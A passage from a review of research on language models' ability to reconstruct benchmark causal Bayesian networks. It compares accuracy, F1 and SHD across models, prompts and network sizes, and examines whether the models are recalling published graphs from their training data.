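Comparing Cancer and Earthquake isolates the effect of subject matter because their graphs have the same shape. In each, two causes point to a middle variable, which points to two effects. The two networks therefore have the same number of variables and edges and the same baseline scores. All three GPT models were 9 to 10 percentage points more accurate on Earthquake, where a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm, which can prompt two neighbours to call.

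One plausible reason is that the Cancer network leaves out some real causal routes. Air pollution and smoking can each cause shortness of breath without causing cancer. Linking either one directly to shortness of breath is therefore reasonable, but the answer key counts it as an error. It is less obvious how a burglary would make a neighbour telephone without setting off the alarm. Both networks are easier than the others because they have only ten pairs of variables and describe familiar events in ordinary words.

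Models score poorly on Sachs even though it is a small network. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on it was 0.53, the lowest of the 14 networks, which include Hailfinder, a network with five times as many variables. The model made 57 errors per wording, and at least 40 of these were false edges, since the network has only 17 edges. In the newer study, the F1 on Sachs was 0.40, the lowest of the 11 networks with up to 20 variables. This is 1.5 times the score from always answering "yes", the smallest ratio of all 26 networks. The models found between five and seven of the 17 edges.

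The subject matter probably accounts for much of this. The variables are proteins and lipids in connected signalling pathways, so almost any two of them have some biological relation. To match the reference graph, a model must know which influences are direct among these eleven molecules. Everyday knowledge doesn't help, and specialists disagree about some of the edges, as the competing versions of the graph show.

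Other small networks show how much subject matter can affect scores. Kitson and Constantinou report an F1 of 0.82 for a nine-variable network that predicts football results and 0.69 for a ten-variable one on earthquake damage to buildings. A ten-variable network on the safety of nuclear waste storage scored only 0.42. Subject matter alone does not explain the differences, since medical networks range from 0.84 for Asia to 0.25 for pneumonia, which is both large and dense.

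### Long prompts and long answers

Zhou and colleagues suggest that models do worse on large networks partly because the prompts get longer. Prompt length cannot explain the results of their main test, because each prompt in that test names only two variables, whatever the size of the network.

The harm from adding data to the prompt does not simply grow with the width of the table, though prompt length could matter because a table of 500 records gets wider with every variable. With data, GPT-4-Turbo's SHD rose from 1,322 to 1,865 on Hailfinder. But it fell from 1,503 to 1,275 on Hepar II and from 1,329 to 994 on Win95pts, both of which have more variables than Hailfinder.

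With whole-graph prompting, a model may instead reach its output limit before it has listed every edge. Babakov and colleagues saw this happen on their largest graphs. In Kitson and Constantinou's study, however, no answer came close to the limit. Claude's longest answer was 5,239 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) out of a possible 16,384, Gemini's was 9,132 out of 65,536, and GPT's was 1,913 out of 32,768. Output limits therefore cannot explain the edges missing from networks of up to 70 variables.

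### Which of the explanations rest on measurements?

In the appendix, Zhou and colleagues describe four kinds of error: failing to recognise colliders, claiming too many edges, relying too much on variable names, and failing to process large tables of data.

The best-supported of these is that models claim too many edges. On Hailfinder, the open models drew an average of 52 arrows out of each variable, when the maximum is 55, and the proprietary models drew 23. The published graph has 1.2. (The paper gives 2.4 for the published graph because it counts each edge at both ends, which makes the models look closer to the truth than they were.)

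Zhou and colleagues' explanation for these extra edges is less convincing. They suggest that models produce overly dense graphs when the true network is dense or has many hubs. But Hailfinder has the fewest edges per variable of the nine networks with 20 or more variables, and the models drew more edges per variable for it than for any other network.

The renaming experiment supports the claim about names. Tests of which models could read tables support the claim about data, but only for prompts that contain data. The evidence on colliders comes from scores that may belong to a different experiment. The paper proposes remedies for large networks, such as dividing the graph into parts, taking a majority vote or limiting the number of causes per variable, but does not test them on these networks.

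Kitson and Constantinou classified the newer models' false edges. Only 7% were real edges with the direction reversed. About six in ten joined variables that are related only indirectly in the published graph, with 31% joining a cause to an indirect effect and 30% joining two variables that share a common cause. Larger networks usually have more of these indirect relations for each real edge, which gives a model more chances to make this mistake.

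## Do larger and newer models do better?

In published results, a language model's size and age are only weakly related to how well it reproduces a benchmark network. On the smallest networks, most of the recent models get nearly everything right. On networks of 20 or more variables, a newer or larger model often does no better than an older or smaller one given the same prompt.

### Size within one family

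In the causality task of CausalBN-Bench, LLaMA-7B, with 7 billion parameters, has a higher F1 than LLaMA-13B, with 13 billion, on 12 of 14 networks. GPT-3.5-Turbo also beats the newer GPT-4 on five networks: Survey, Asia, Sachs, Alarm and Barley.

These results are weak evidence that size doesn't matter. The smaller open models answered "yes" to nearly every question, so comparing them reveals little about their causal knowledge.

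A small model can clearly outscore a larger one just by answering "no" more often. Under Zhou and colleagues' scoring, a model that answers "yes" to every question about the Alarm network has an F1 of 0.06. A model that guessed "yes" or "no" with equal probability would find about 23 of the 46 edges and correctly reject about 643 of the 1,286 pairs without an edge, for an F1 of 0.37. The best open model on that network, LLaMA-33B, has an F1 of 0.33.

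Probabilities give a fairer comparison than yes/no answers. Darvariu and colleagues record the probability a model assigns to each of the three options in their pairwise prompt. One of their measures is the share of true edges for which the model finds the correct direction more probable than the reverse. A model that leans towards "yes" can still do well on this measure if it gives the right pairs a higher probability. They ran LLaMA2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, but tested the two larger versions only on Asia to save computing time. Asia has eight edges, so one edge changes the share by 12.5 percentage points. The test is too small to settle whether size helps, and it cannot show what happens on a larger network like Alarm.

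### Nine models, one prompt

Zhang and colleagues provide the widest comparison of later models. Their method, PromptBN, uses no data records. It sends the model a single prompt with the name, description and possible values of every variable. The model returns the direct causes of each variable and, separately, a list of edges. If the two disagree or the edges form a loop, the program queries the model again.

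They ran five OpenAI models, two from Google and two open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Every model reproduced Asia exactly in all five runs, and seven of the nine made no errors on Cancer, so these two networks can no longer separate the models. The table gives the average SHD on the other seven networks. Blockchain, Covid and Disputed3 come from the newer bnRep collection. The last column, calculated for this report, is the normalised SHD averaged over six of these networks, leaving out Insurance.

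| Model | Child | Insurance | Alarm | Hailfinder | Blockchain | Covid | Disputed3 | Average, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 46.2 | 32.0 | 64.0 | 14.4 | 44.0 | 26.4 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2 | 39.6 | 37.6 | 71.2 | 16.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 0.97 |
| o4-mini | 22.8 | 43.2 | 46.8 | 81.8 | 13.2 | 42.8 | 19.6 | 1.00 |
| o3 | 21.6 | 35.6 | 41.8 | 76.8 | 15.2 | 45.0 | 15.6 | 0.98 |
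| o3-pro | 22.2 | 37.6 | 44.8 | 79.6 | 12.8 | 44.2 | 9.8 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.2 | 47.4 | 40.4 | 54.4 | 14.0 | 39.8 | 28.0 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.4 | 33.0 | 14.2 | 71.8 | 9.6 | 41.8 | 9.4 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.2 | – | – | 65.8 | 16.2 | 41.4 | 28.2 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18.2 | 48.8 | 48.8 | 65.4 | 13.6 | 44.2 | 5.2 | 0.88 |
| Graph with no edges | 25 | 52 | 46 | 66 | 13 | 34 | 34 | 1.00 |

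DeepSeek-V3 has no scores on Insurance and Alarm because its answers did not follow the required format. DeepSeek-R1's SHD of 48.8 on Insurance is probably a copy of its Alarm result. Another score, the share of all possible ordered pairs on which the predicted and true graphs differ, is also the same for both networks, at 0.037. That share would mean about 51 wrong pairs on Alarm, which fits an SHD of 48.8, but only about 27 on Insurance, which is too few.

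OpenAI's models barely improved. GPT-4o, the oldest model in the test, averages 0.95, and o3-pro, which Zhang and colleagues describe as OpenAI's strongest reasoning model, averages 0.94. On Alarm, o3-pro does worse than GPT-4o, with 44.8 errors against 32.0. Both models' scores vary by about five or six errors between runs, so with five runs each this gap is unlikely to be due to chance, though smaller gaps often are. On Child, o3's score varies by almost six errors between runs, which is more than the gap between the highest and lowest averages of the nine models.

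Gemini 2.5 Pro is the exception, averaging 0.73 against 0.94 for the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. It has the lowest SHD on Insurance, Alarm and Blockchain, but most of its lead comes from Alarm, where it makes fewer than half as many errors as any other model. Alarm is also one of the most widely published networks, so this isolated jump is hard to interpret.

Five of the models (o4-mini, o3, o3-pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) are reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. They do better than the other four models on some networks but not on others. On Disputed3, all five reasoning models beat all four of the others, with an average SHD of 12 against 26. They also do better on Insurance and Blockchain. On Child the two groups have the same average, 20.6, and on Covid they are within one error of each other. On Hailfinder the reasoning models do worse, with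 75 errors against 64.

One possible reason for the reversal is the number of edges each model predicts, since predicting fewer edges gives a better SHD when most predicted edges are wrong. Five of the nine models do worse than an empty graph on Hailfinder, and all nine do on Covid. Precision and recall would show whether the reasoning models found more real edges on Hailfinder along with more false ones, but the comparison includes only distances.

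The prompting method makes a larger difference than the choice of model. On Hailfinder, the nine models made between 54 and 82 errors with the single prompt. Zhang and colleagues also ran the two older methods on Hailfinder, where breadth-first expansion produced 243 errors and pairwise questioning produced 551.

### A warning about comparing distances

Zhang and colleagues count errors only after removing the arrowheads that observational data cannot determine. This method doesn't penalize a model for reversing an edge such as the one from smoking to bronchitis, if the rest of its graph is right. But it can also count a single mistake as several errors.

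If the Cancer network is given one false edge, from pollution to smoking, its ordinary SHD is 1. But pollution and smoking then no longer form a collider at cancer, because this kind of collider requires that its two causes not be linked. Without it, observations cannot determine the direction of any edge, so all four correct edges lose their arrowheads. SHD computed after removing these arrowheads is 5, worse than the 4 for an empty graph.

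PromptBN's scores cannot be ranked against the ordinary SHD values in other studies, even for the same network. The errors that o3-pro made on Cancer also need careful interpretation. Its SHD was 1 in every run, so its graph differed from the answer key by one edge. If that edge joined smoking directly to shortness of breath, the model's answer was medically reasonable.

### Three sizes of Qwen3

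Alibaba's open Qwen3 models come in several sizes, which allows a cleaner test of the effect of size. In *CauScientist*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions to produce whole graphs from information about the variables, without data. The scores are averages of five runs.

| Network | F1, 14B | F1, 32B | SHD, 14B | SHD, 32B | SHD, no edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
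| Cancer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Asia | 0.74 | 0.92 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 8 |
| Child | 0.48 | 0.52 | 23.6 | 25.4 | 25 |
| Alarm | 0.36 | 0.34 | 54.2 | 61.8 | 46 |

The larger model is much better on Asia, but the printed prompt introduces the model as an expert in "asia domain knowledge", which reveals the network's name and may have helped the model recall the graph. On Child, the larger model finds about 14 of the 25 edges and the smaller one about 12, but the larger model also adds about two more false edges, so its F1 is higher and its SHD is worse. On Alarm, both find about 16 of the 46 edges. The larger model predicts about 49 edges and the smaller one about 42, so the larger model adds about seven more false edges.

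Size made a clearer difference when the models had to edit a graph. In a second experiment, Peng and colleagues had the models propose one change at a time, such as adding or reversing an edge. A program rejected impossible changes, such as deleting an edge that did not exist or creating a loop, and checked the rest against data. Of the smaller model's proposals, 61% were impossible and 21% passed both checks, compared with 40% and 31% for the larger model. The larger model kept better track of the current graph, which is a different skill from knowing what causes what.

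Larger models did worse in another study. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution* (Batool, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions and GPT-4o on five small networks outside the classic set. The table gives F1 scores for prompts that included descriptions of the variables. The always-"yes" scores are calculated from the size of each network.

| Network | Variables | Edges | Always "yes" | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | GPT-4o |
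|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coma | 5 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Milk filtration | 6 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Gait | 8 | 16 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 9 | 17 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Cerebral palsy | 11 | 30 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Qwen3-8B matches or beats Qwen3-14B on all five networks, and it beats GPT-4o on four. Qwen3-14B averages 0.38, less than the 0.43 for always answering "yes". Without the descriptions, it scores 0 on the milk filtration and Alzheimer's networks because it names no correct edges. Random answers would normally include a few, so the cause is more likely a tendency to claim few edges or a problem with the answer format than a lack of causal knowledge. None of the three models beats always answering "yes" on Gait, whose variables combine several measurements.

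The descriptions mattered more than the choice between Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o. They raised the average F1 from 0.46 to 0.63 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.35 to 0.57 for GPT-4o. Most of Qwen3-8B's gain came from the Alzheimer's disease network, where its F1 rose from 0.11 to 0.73.

### GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5

The newest models with published results are small, cheap proprietary ones. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, Tench and Demeester (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, released in August 2025, to settle disagreements between structure-learning algorithms. They asked it both whether two variables have any causal relationship, direct or indirect, and which of the two comes first.

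| Network | Correct on direction | Correct on existence |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 100% | 68% |
| Football results | 100% | 92% |
| Property investment | 84% | 44% |
| Alarm | 83% | 52% |
| Respiratory disease (SimSUM) | 100% | 76% |

GPT-5 nano does much better on the direction questions than guessing, which would get about half of them right. On questions about whether a causal relation exists, its scores for Alarm and the property network are no better than guessing.

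The questions were probably harder than average, because they covered pairs the algorithms were uncertain about. The prompt for Alarm made its questions easier by including general rules, such as that measurements cannot cause the physiological states they measure, but the model still got about one in six directions wrong on that network. Tench and Demeester attribute some of the errors about whether a link exists to the answer key. For example, Alarm has no causal link from a kinked breathing tube to a pulmonary shunt (blood passing through the lungs without picking up oxygen), but a model could reasonably expect a blocked tube to affect ventilation and so cause a shunt.

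Li and Russo (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, compared GPT-5 mini with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked each model five times which arrows a graph must have and which it cannot have, and kept only the arrows that appeared in all five answers. GPT-5 mini's arrows were less accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash's, but after the researchers combined the arrows with data, the final graphs often did not differ significantly.

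They also tested a language model alone on 54 random graphs, with variables named after concepts from CauseNet, a collection of cause-and-effect statements extracted from web pages. With breadth-first expansion and no data, the model reached an F1 of 0.63 on graphs with 5 variables, 0.44 with 10 and 0.36 with 15. Its average SHD was 2.7, 13.3 and 18.8, against 5.3, 12.6 and 17.0 for a statistical algorithm that found practically no edges. So by SHD, this 2025 model beat a nearly empty graph only at the smallest size. The prompts also included descriptions written by another language model that had seen the true graph, which should have made the task easier.

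Kitson and Constantinou tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model from October 2025, alongside Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. Their scores without data pool the three models' answers, as described above. They give separate scores only after merging each model's edges with graphs learned from 10,000 records. The average F1 over the 26 networks was then 0.71 for GPT-4.1 mini, 0.70 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.68 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The oldest model did best, but the data contribute half of each graph and would hide most differences between models. Using all three models together gave 0.76, a larger gain than the gap between the best and worst models.

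### Which models have results

The table lists this section's tests of later models. Scores in different rows are not directly comparable because the tasks or metrics differ.

| Study | Models | Networks | Prompt | Score | Data used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, o3, o3-pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | Asia, Cancer, Child, Insurance, Alarm, Hailfinder and 3 newer ones | Whole graph | SHD, ignoring directions that data cannot settle | No |
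| Peng and colleagues | Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B | Cancer, Asia, Child, Alarm | Whole graph | F1, SHD | No |
| Batool and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, GPT-4o | 5 outside the classic set | With and without descriptions | F1 | No |
| Kitson and Constantinou | Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini | 26, from 8 to 70 variables | Whole graph, disguised names | F1, SHD | Only in the separate scores |
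| Li and Russo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54 random graphs | Breadth-first | F1, SHD | No |
| Tench and Demeester | GPT-5 nano | Asia, Alarm and 3 others | Selected pairs | Accuracy | To select the pairs |

None of these studies includes a model from the GPT-6, Claude Fable, Gemini 4 or Kimi families. The strongest models in the table, such as o3-pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, and the only GPT-5 models are the small versions. Results were flat across OpenAI's models up to o3-pro, so later models may not do better on these networks, but Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that a single release can bring a large change.

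### Open and proprietary models

The gap between open and proprietary models was wide among the 2023 models in CausalBN-Bench, though part of it came from differences in how well the models followed instructions. The gap between GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 in CausalGraphBench was smaller.

In the PromptBN results, the gap between open and proprietary models depends on the proprietary model. DeepSeek-R1 averages 0.88 (lower is better), ahead of all five OpenAI models and Gemini 2.0 Flash but behind Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.73. Excluding the Alarm network, R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are almost level, at 0.84 and 0.81. R1 also has the best score of any model on Disputed3, with 5.2 errors against a reference network of 34 edges. Qwen3-8B, a far smaller open model, does better than GPT-4o on four of the five networks in Batool and colleagues' study, although GPT-4o was an old model by then.

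On these networks, open models from 2025 performed about as well as most proprietary models tested alongside them, though one proprietary model was ahead. Open models still had more trouble giving answers in the required format. DeepSeek-V3 could not produce a usable graph for Insurance or Alarm, but on the five larger networks where it did, its average normalised SHD was 1.03, close to GPT-4o's 1.01. A stricter output template or a program that repairs the answer could fix a formatting failure, but not a lack of knowledge. The PromptBN scores leave out invalid answers, so they do not show how often each model needed another attempt.

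## Are models recalling published graphs?

Most of the classic networks date from the 1980s and 1990s, and their graphs are freely available on the web. The bnlearn repository provides each network as a plain text file that lists every variable's direct causes. A language model that had memorized the file for Asia could reproduce all eight edges without any knowledge of lung disease.

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's answers in a model's training text. Companies such as OpenAI do not publish that text, so researchers test for contamination indirectly by giving a model part of a benchmark, sometimes only its title, and checking whether it can supply the rest. A model may be unable to reproduce a file that was in its training text. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* that this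 depends on the size of the model and how often the text appeared.

A model may also have memorized a network's variables but not its edges. It may have memorized neither and still answer well, because it learned from thousands of other texts that, for example, smoking causes lung cancer. Recall of a graph is therefore hard to distinguish from general knowledge.

### Asking for the variables of a named network

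Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2024), in *Scalability of Bayesian Network Structure Elicitation with Large Language Models*, gave a model the title of the paper that introduced a network, plus a web address if the network was online. They asked for the network's variables, then for its edges in a second prompt. As a control, they asked about two papers that do not exist. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 listed variables for these as they did for the real papers, so a plausible list from either model is weak evidence of recall. GPT-4 was more cautious, and for many real networks it replied that the paper gave no detailed list.

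For Alarm, however, GPT-4 listed 37 variables, the correct number, and its list included 86% of the real variables, spelled as in the public file. For Insurance, it listed 52% of the real variables. The researchers dropped both networks from their later experiments.

GPT-4's edges were much less accurate. It gave about 42 edges for Alarm, and the reported SHD of 60 implies that about 14 were right. For Insurance it gave about 24, of which about 12 were right. A graph with no edges would have an SHD of 46 on Alarm, which is better than GPT-4's, and 52 on Insurance, the same as GPT-4's.

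Babakov and colleagues repeated the probe in CausalGraphBench with newer models. The table gives the share of each network's variables that the models named. The GPT-4 column comes from the 2024 study.

| Network | Variables | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 5 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Asia, without "either" | 7 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sachs | 11 | – | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Insurance | 27 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
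| Alarm | 37 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| Barley | 48 | – | 0 | 0.10 |
| Hailfinder | 56 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Hepar II | 70 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Win95pts | 76 | – | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The low values in this table could come from guessing, because the prompt also describes the network's purpose and field. GPT-4o named five of the six variables in a little-known network about strokes by listing 17 candidates. Babakov and colleagues therefore flagged a network only if the model found more than 85% of the variables and listed within 15% of the true number. They flagged Cancer and Asia for both models and Alarm for GPT-4o. They did not flag Sachs, where GPT-4o named all 11 variables in a list of 13, because the list was 18% too long. But they applied the rule inconsistently, since they flagged Asia for Llama-3.3 even though its list was 29% too long.

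When asked for the edges of the flagged networks, both models reproduced Cancer exactly. For Asia, both gave four of the eight edges and no wrong ones. GPT-4o named 35 of Alarm's variables without a mistake, which nobody could do by guessing, so the network was evidently in its training data. But it could not reproduce the graph. Although it gave the right number of edges, 46, its normalised SHD of 1.43 means only about 13 were correct.

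Two studies from 2026 ran similar probes. Batool and colleagues gave models the name of a dataset and the title of its paper, and counted only exact matches to the variable names. GPT-4o named all 11 variables of Sachs, Qwen3-14B named 8 and Qwen3-8B named 6. On five other graphs, the best result was 4 out of 11, by GPT-4o on a graph about cerebral palsy. Batool and colleagues moved Sachs out of their main results, and they acknowledge that the probe cannot rule out earlier exposure to the other five. Exact matching also misses synonyms. GPT-4o named none of the Coma network's five variables in this test, but it named two in CausalGraphBench, which accepted matches in meaning.

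Tench and Demeester asked GPT-5 nano for the edges of five networks, giving only a name and a few words on the subject, such as "ALARM clinical monitoring". The answers varied widely:

- For Asia, it gave eight sensible edges but left out the artificial variable "either", so that tuberculosis and lung cancer each pointed straight to the X-ray result and to shortness of breath.
- For the football network, two of its edges matched the published graph.
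- For the property network, none did.
- For SimSUM, the network on respiratory disease, 5 of its 20 variables matched.
- For Alarm, it returned an empty list, even after the researchers told it to do its best.

Tench and Demeester conclude that the model has largely memorised Asia and little or nothing of the others. Its answer for Asia is close to perfect only if the variable "either" is ignored. Against the full published graph, four of the model's eight edges are wrong and four real edges are missing, so its SHD is the same as an empty graph's. The model had probably not stored the file. It could list the diseases in the example, but it could have learned those from textbooks and tutorials.

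The empty list for Alarm is weak evidence against recall, because a model can decline to answer and still use what it has stored when it sees the variable names. The same model's answers about whether two variables are causally related are more informative. It did better on the football network, which it could not reproduce, than on Asia, so recall was not the main source of its correct answers there.

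### Filling in the rest of a graph

Srivastava and colleagues gave GPT-4 the name of a dataset and a random part of its graph, and asked for what was missing. They used three tests:

- M1 gives some of the variables and asks for the others.
- M2 gives all the variables and some of the edges, and asks for the other edges.
- M3 gives some of the variables with the edges among them, and asks for everything else.

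They ran each test with 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the material given. The table lists the F1 scores.

| Test | Given | Asia | Cancer | Earthquake | Child | Insurance | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1, variables | 0% | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| M1, variables | 25% | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| M1, variables | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
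| M1, variables | 75% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| M2, edges | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| M2, edges | 25% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| M2, edges | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| M2, edges | 75% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| M3, variables | 0% | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.97 |
| M3, variables | 25% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
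| M3, variables | 50% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| M3, variables | 75% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| M3, edges | 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| M3, edges | 25% | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| M3, edges | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| M3, edges | 75% | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Srivastava and colleagues take the high scores, especially those with nothing given, as strong evidence that GPT-4 has memorised several of these datasets. They include the perfect M2 scores on the three smallest networks in that evidence.

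M2 is the weakest of the three tests of recall. It gives the model no edges, so it differs from the ordinary benchmark task, in which a model sees the variables and lists the edges, only in naming the dataset. A perfect score on Cancer could come from a stored graph or from knowing that smoking causes cancer and cancer shows up on X-rays. The name does not seem to have helped on Child, where GPT-4 scored 0.44 in M2 and 0.46 when Jiralerspong and colleagues asked it for the edges breadth-first.

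M1 with nothing given is a cleaner test of recall, because general knowledge cannot supply the variables. The name "Child" does not suggest a network about newborn babies with heart disease, or variables such as birth asphyxia and the distribution of hypoxia. GPT-4 still named all 20 variables, and all 37 of Alarm's. For Insurance its F1 was only 0.06, although it named half the variables when Babakov and colleagues also supplied the title of the paper and the web address. So the result depends partly on how strong a cue the prompt provides.

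GPT-4 recalled variables better than edges. When it had to produce the whole Child network from its name, it got every variable right, but its F1 on the edges was 0.17. On Alarm, it scored 0.97 on the variables and 0.43 on the edges. Even the 0.43 is not pure recall, because a model that has listed the variables can work out many of the edges from their meaning.

Some of the scores are too erratic to interpret. GPT-4 named all of Child's variables when given none, but scored 0.06 when given half of them. Repeating the full list, including the half already in the prompt, would have scored 0.67. On Alarm, its M2 score falls from 0.49 to 0 as the prompt reveals more edges. Some fall is expected, since fewer edges are left to find and each false one lowers the score more, but listing every edge would still have scored about 0.4 with three quarters of them given. A score of 0 means that GPT-4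 named none of the dozen or so missing edges, which is hard to reconcile with a stored copy of the graph.

When the prompt gives only a network's name, M1 and M3 both require a model to list the network's variables, yet the score for Asia is 0.75 in one and 0.25 in the other. Spelling may explain part of the gap. The public file uses short labels such as "tub" and "dysp", so under exact matching a model that wrote "tuberculosis" would lose marks until the prompt showed it the format. Srivastava and colleagues report a single score for each condition, with no measure of variation between runs.

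### Taking information out of the prompt

Zhang and colleagues argue that recall does not explain their results. They ran three "contamination tests" of PromptBN, their single-prompt method, giving OpenAI's o3 only the variables' names, only their descriptions, or all the usual information with the variables in a random order. The table shows the average SHD.

| Network | Names only | Descriptions only | Random order | Normal prompt | Graph with no edges |
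|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Cancer | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 4 |
| Child | 27.3 | 31.3 | 24.8 | 21.6 | 25 |
| Insurance | 41.3 | 44.3 | 37.4 | 35.6 | 52 |
| Alarm | 43.8 | 43.8 | 48.4 | 41.8 | 46 |
| Hailfinder | 118.7 | 119.8 | 97.8 | 76.8 | 66 |

Zhang and colleagues reason that a model with a stored graph could rebuild it from partial information. With partial information, o3's errors rose sharply on all the "non-trivial" networks, so they conclude that it was reasoning from the full descriptions and not retrieving a template.

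The argument does not work for Asia and Cancer, the only two networks on which o3 comes close to zero errors. o3's scores there are practically the same whatever the prompt contains. Both recall and good general knowledge would produce this pattern, so the test cannot distinguish them on the networks where the suspicion of recall is strongest.

o3 did poorly on the larger networks, so there is little to explain. Its Alarm score barely changes without the descriptions (43.8 against 41.8), and both scores are close to the empty graph's 46. The clearest rise is on Hailfinder, where o3 was already worse than an empty graph with the normal prompt. These results show that o3 had no usable copy of the larger graphs, but they are weaker evidence that its correct edges came from reasoning. Zhang and colleagues took most of the descriptions and distributions from the published software packages, so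 the fuller prompt also makes a network easier to recognise.

KaPatel, Nikiforova and colleagues (2026), in *DMCD*, also favour reasoning over recall. In their method, GPT-5.2 drafts a graph from variable names and descriptions, then revises it using statistical tests. They conclude from probing experiments, and from experiments that removed parts of the method, that its gains come from interpreting the descriptions and not from memorised graphs. Their benchmarks are outside the classic set, so the results do not show whether models recall Asia. On the Tennessee Eastman Process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant, the method's F1 was only 0.21, which makes it unlikely that the model had memorised the plant's causal graph. On a set of six weather and environmental variables, F1 was 0.75.

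### Scores on less familiar graphs

A more direct way to measure the effect of recall is to compare a model's scores on graphs it has probably seen with its scores on graphs it probably has not. In CausalGraphBench, the average normalised SHD on small graphs with signs of contamination was 0.06 for both GPT-4o and Llama-3.3. On small graphs without such signs, it was 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.99 for Llama-3.3.

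The contaminated group has only two graphs, Cancer and Asia, and an average of 0.06 amounts to one mistake in twelve edges. The other eight small graphs cover subjects such as aircraft vulnerability, forensic evidence and milk filtration. Most people could draw Cancer correctly but would struggle with aircraft vulnerability, so part of the gap comes from how familiar the subject is.

Whatever the cause, the two famous graphs, Cancer and Asia, strongly affect the averages. Without them, GPT-4o's average score on the ten small graphs worsens from 0.65 to 0.80, and Llama-3.3's from 0.81 to 0.99. Almost all of Llama-3.3's apparent advantage over an empty graph came from these two graphs.

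Contamination did not help on Alarm. GPT-4o's normalised SHD there was 1.43, against 0.98 on other graphs of similar size. (The figure of 1.43 is also its score in the edge probe, which used a different prompt, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

Srivastava and colleagues approached the problem by collecting graphs from papers published after GPT-4's training text ended in 2021. They found four:

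- The Alzheimer's graph has 11 variables, including age, education and brain volumes from MRI scans. Five experts each drew a graph, and the final version keeps the edges that at least two of them drew.
- The Covid-19 respiratory graph, released in February 2022, follows the infection from the entry of the virus to symptoms. It also has 11 variables, and between 7 and 12 experts helped to build it.
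- The Covid-19 complications graph extends it to the heart, kidneys, blood vessels and other organs, with 63 variables.
- The Swedish transport graph is about delays on bus routes. Nobody knows the true graph, so experts listed ten edges that must exist and ten that cannot.

The table gives GPT-4's F1 on each of them, with the score for always answering "yes" calculated from the size of the graph.

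| Graph | Variables | Edges | Always "yes" | GPT-4, every pair | GPT-4, breadth-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's | 11 | 19 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Covid-19, respiratory | 11 | 20 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Swedish transport | 11 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Covid-19, complications | 63 | 138 | 0.07 | – | 0.05 |

Srivastava and colleagues compare the Alzheimer's graph with Asia. The same breadth-first method had an F1 of 0.93 on Asia and 0.56 on the Alzheimer's graph. (The second figure is from their results section. Their introduction gives 0.54, but the precision and recall they report fit 0.56.) The Alzheimer's graph has more than twice as many edges as Asia, although they describe the two as similar in size. It is also harder for people. The five experts disagreed substantially, so a competent doctor working alone could score well below 1. The drop in F1 therefore overstates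 how much GPT-4 lost by not having seen the graph.

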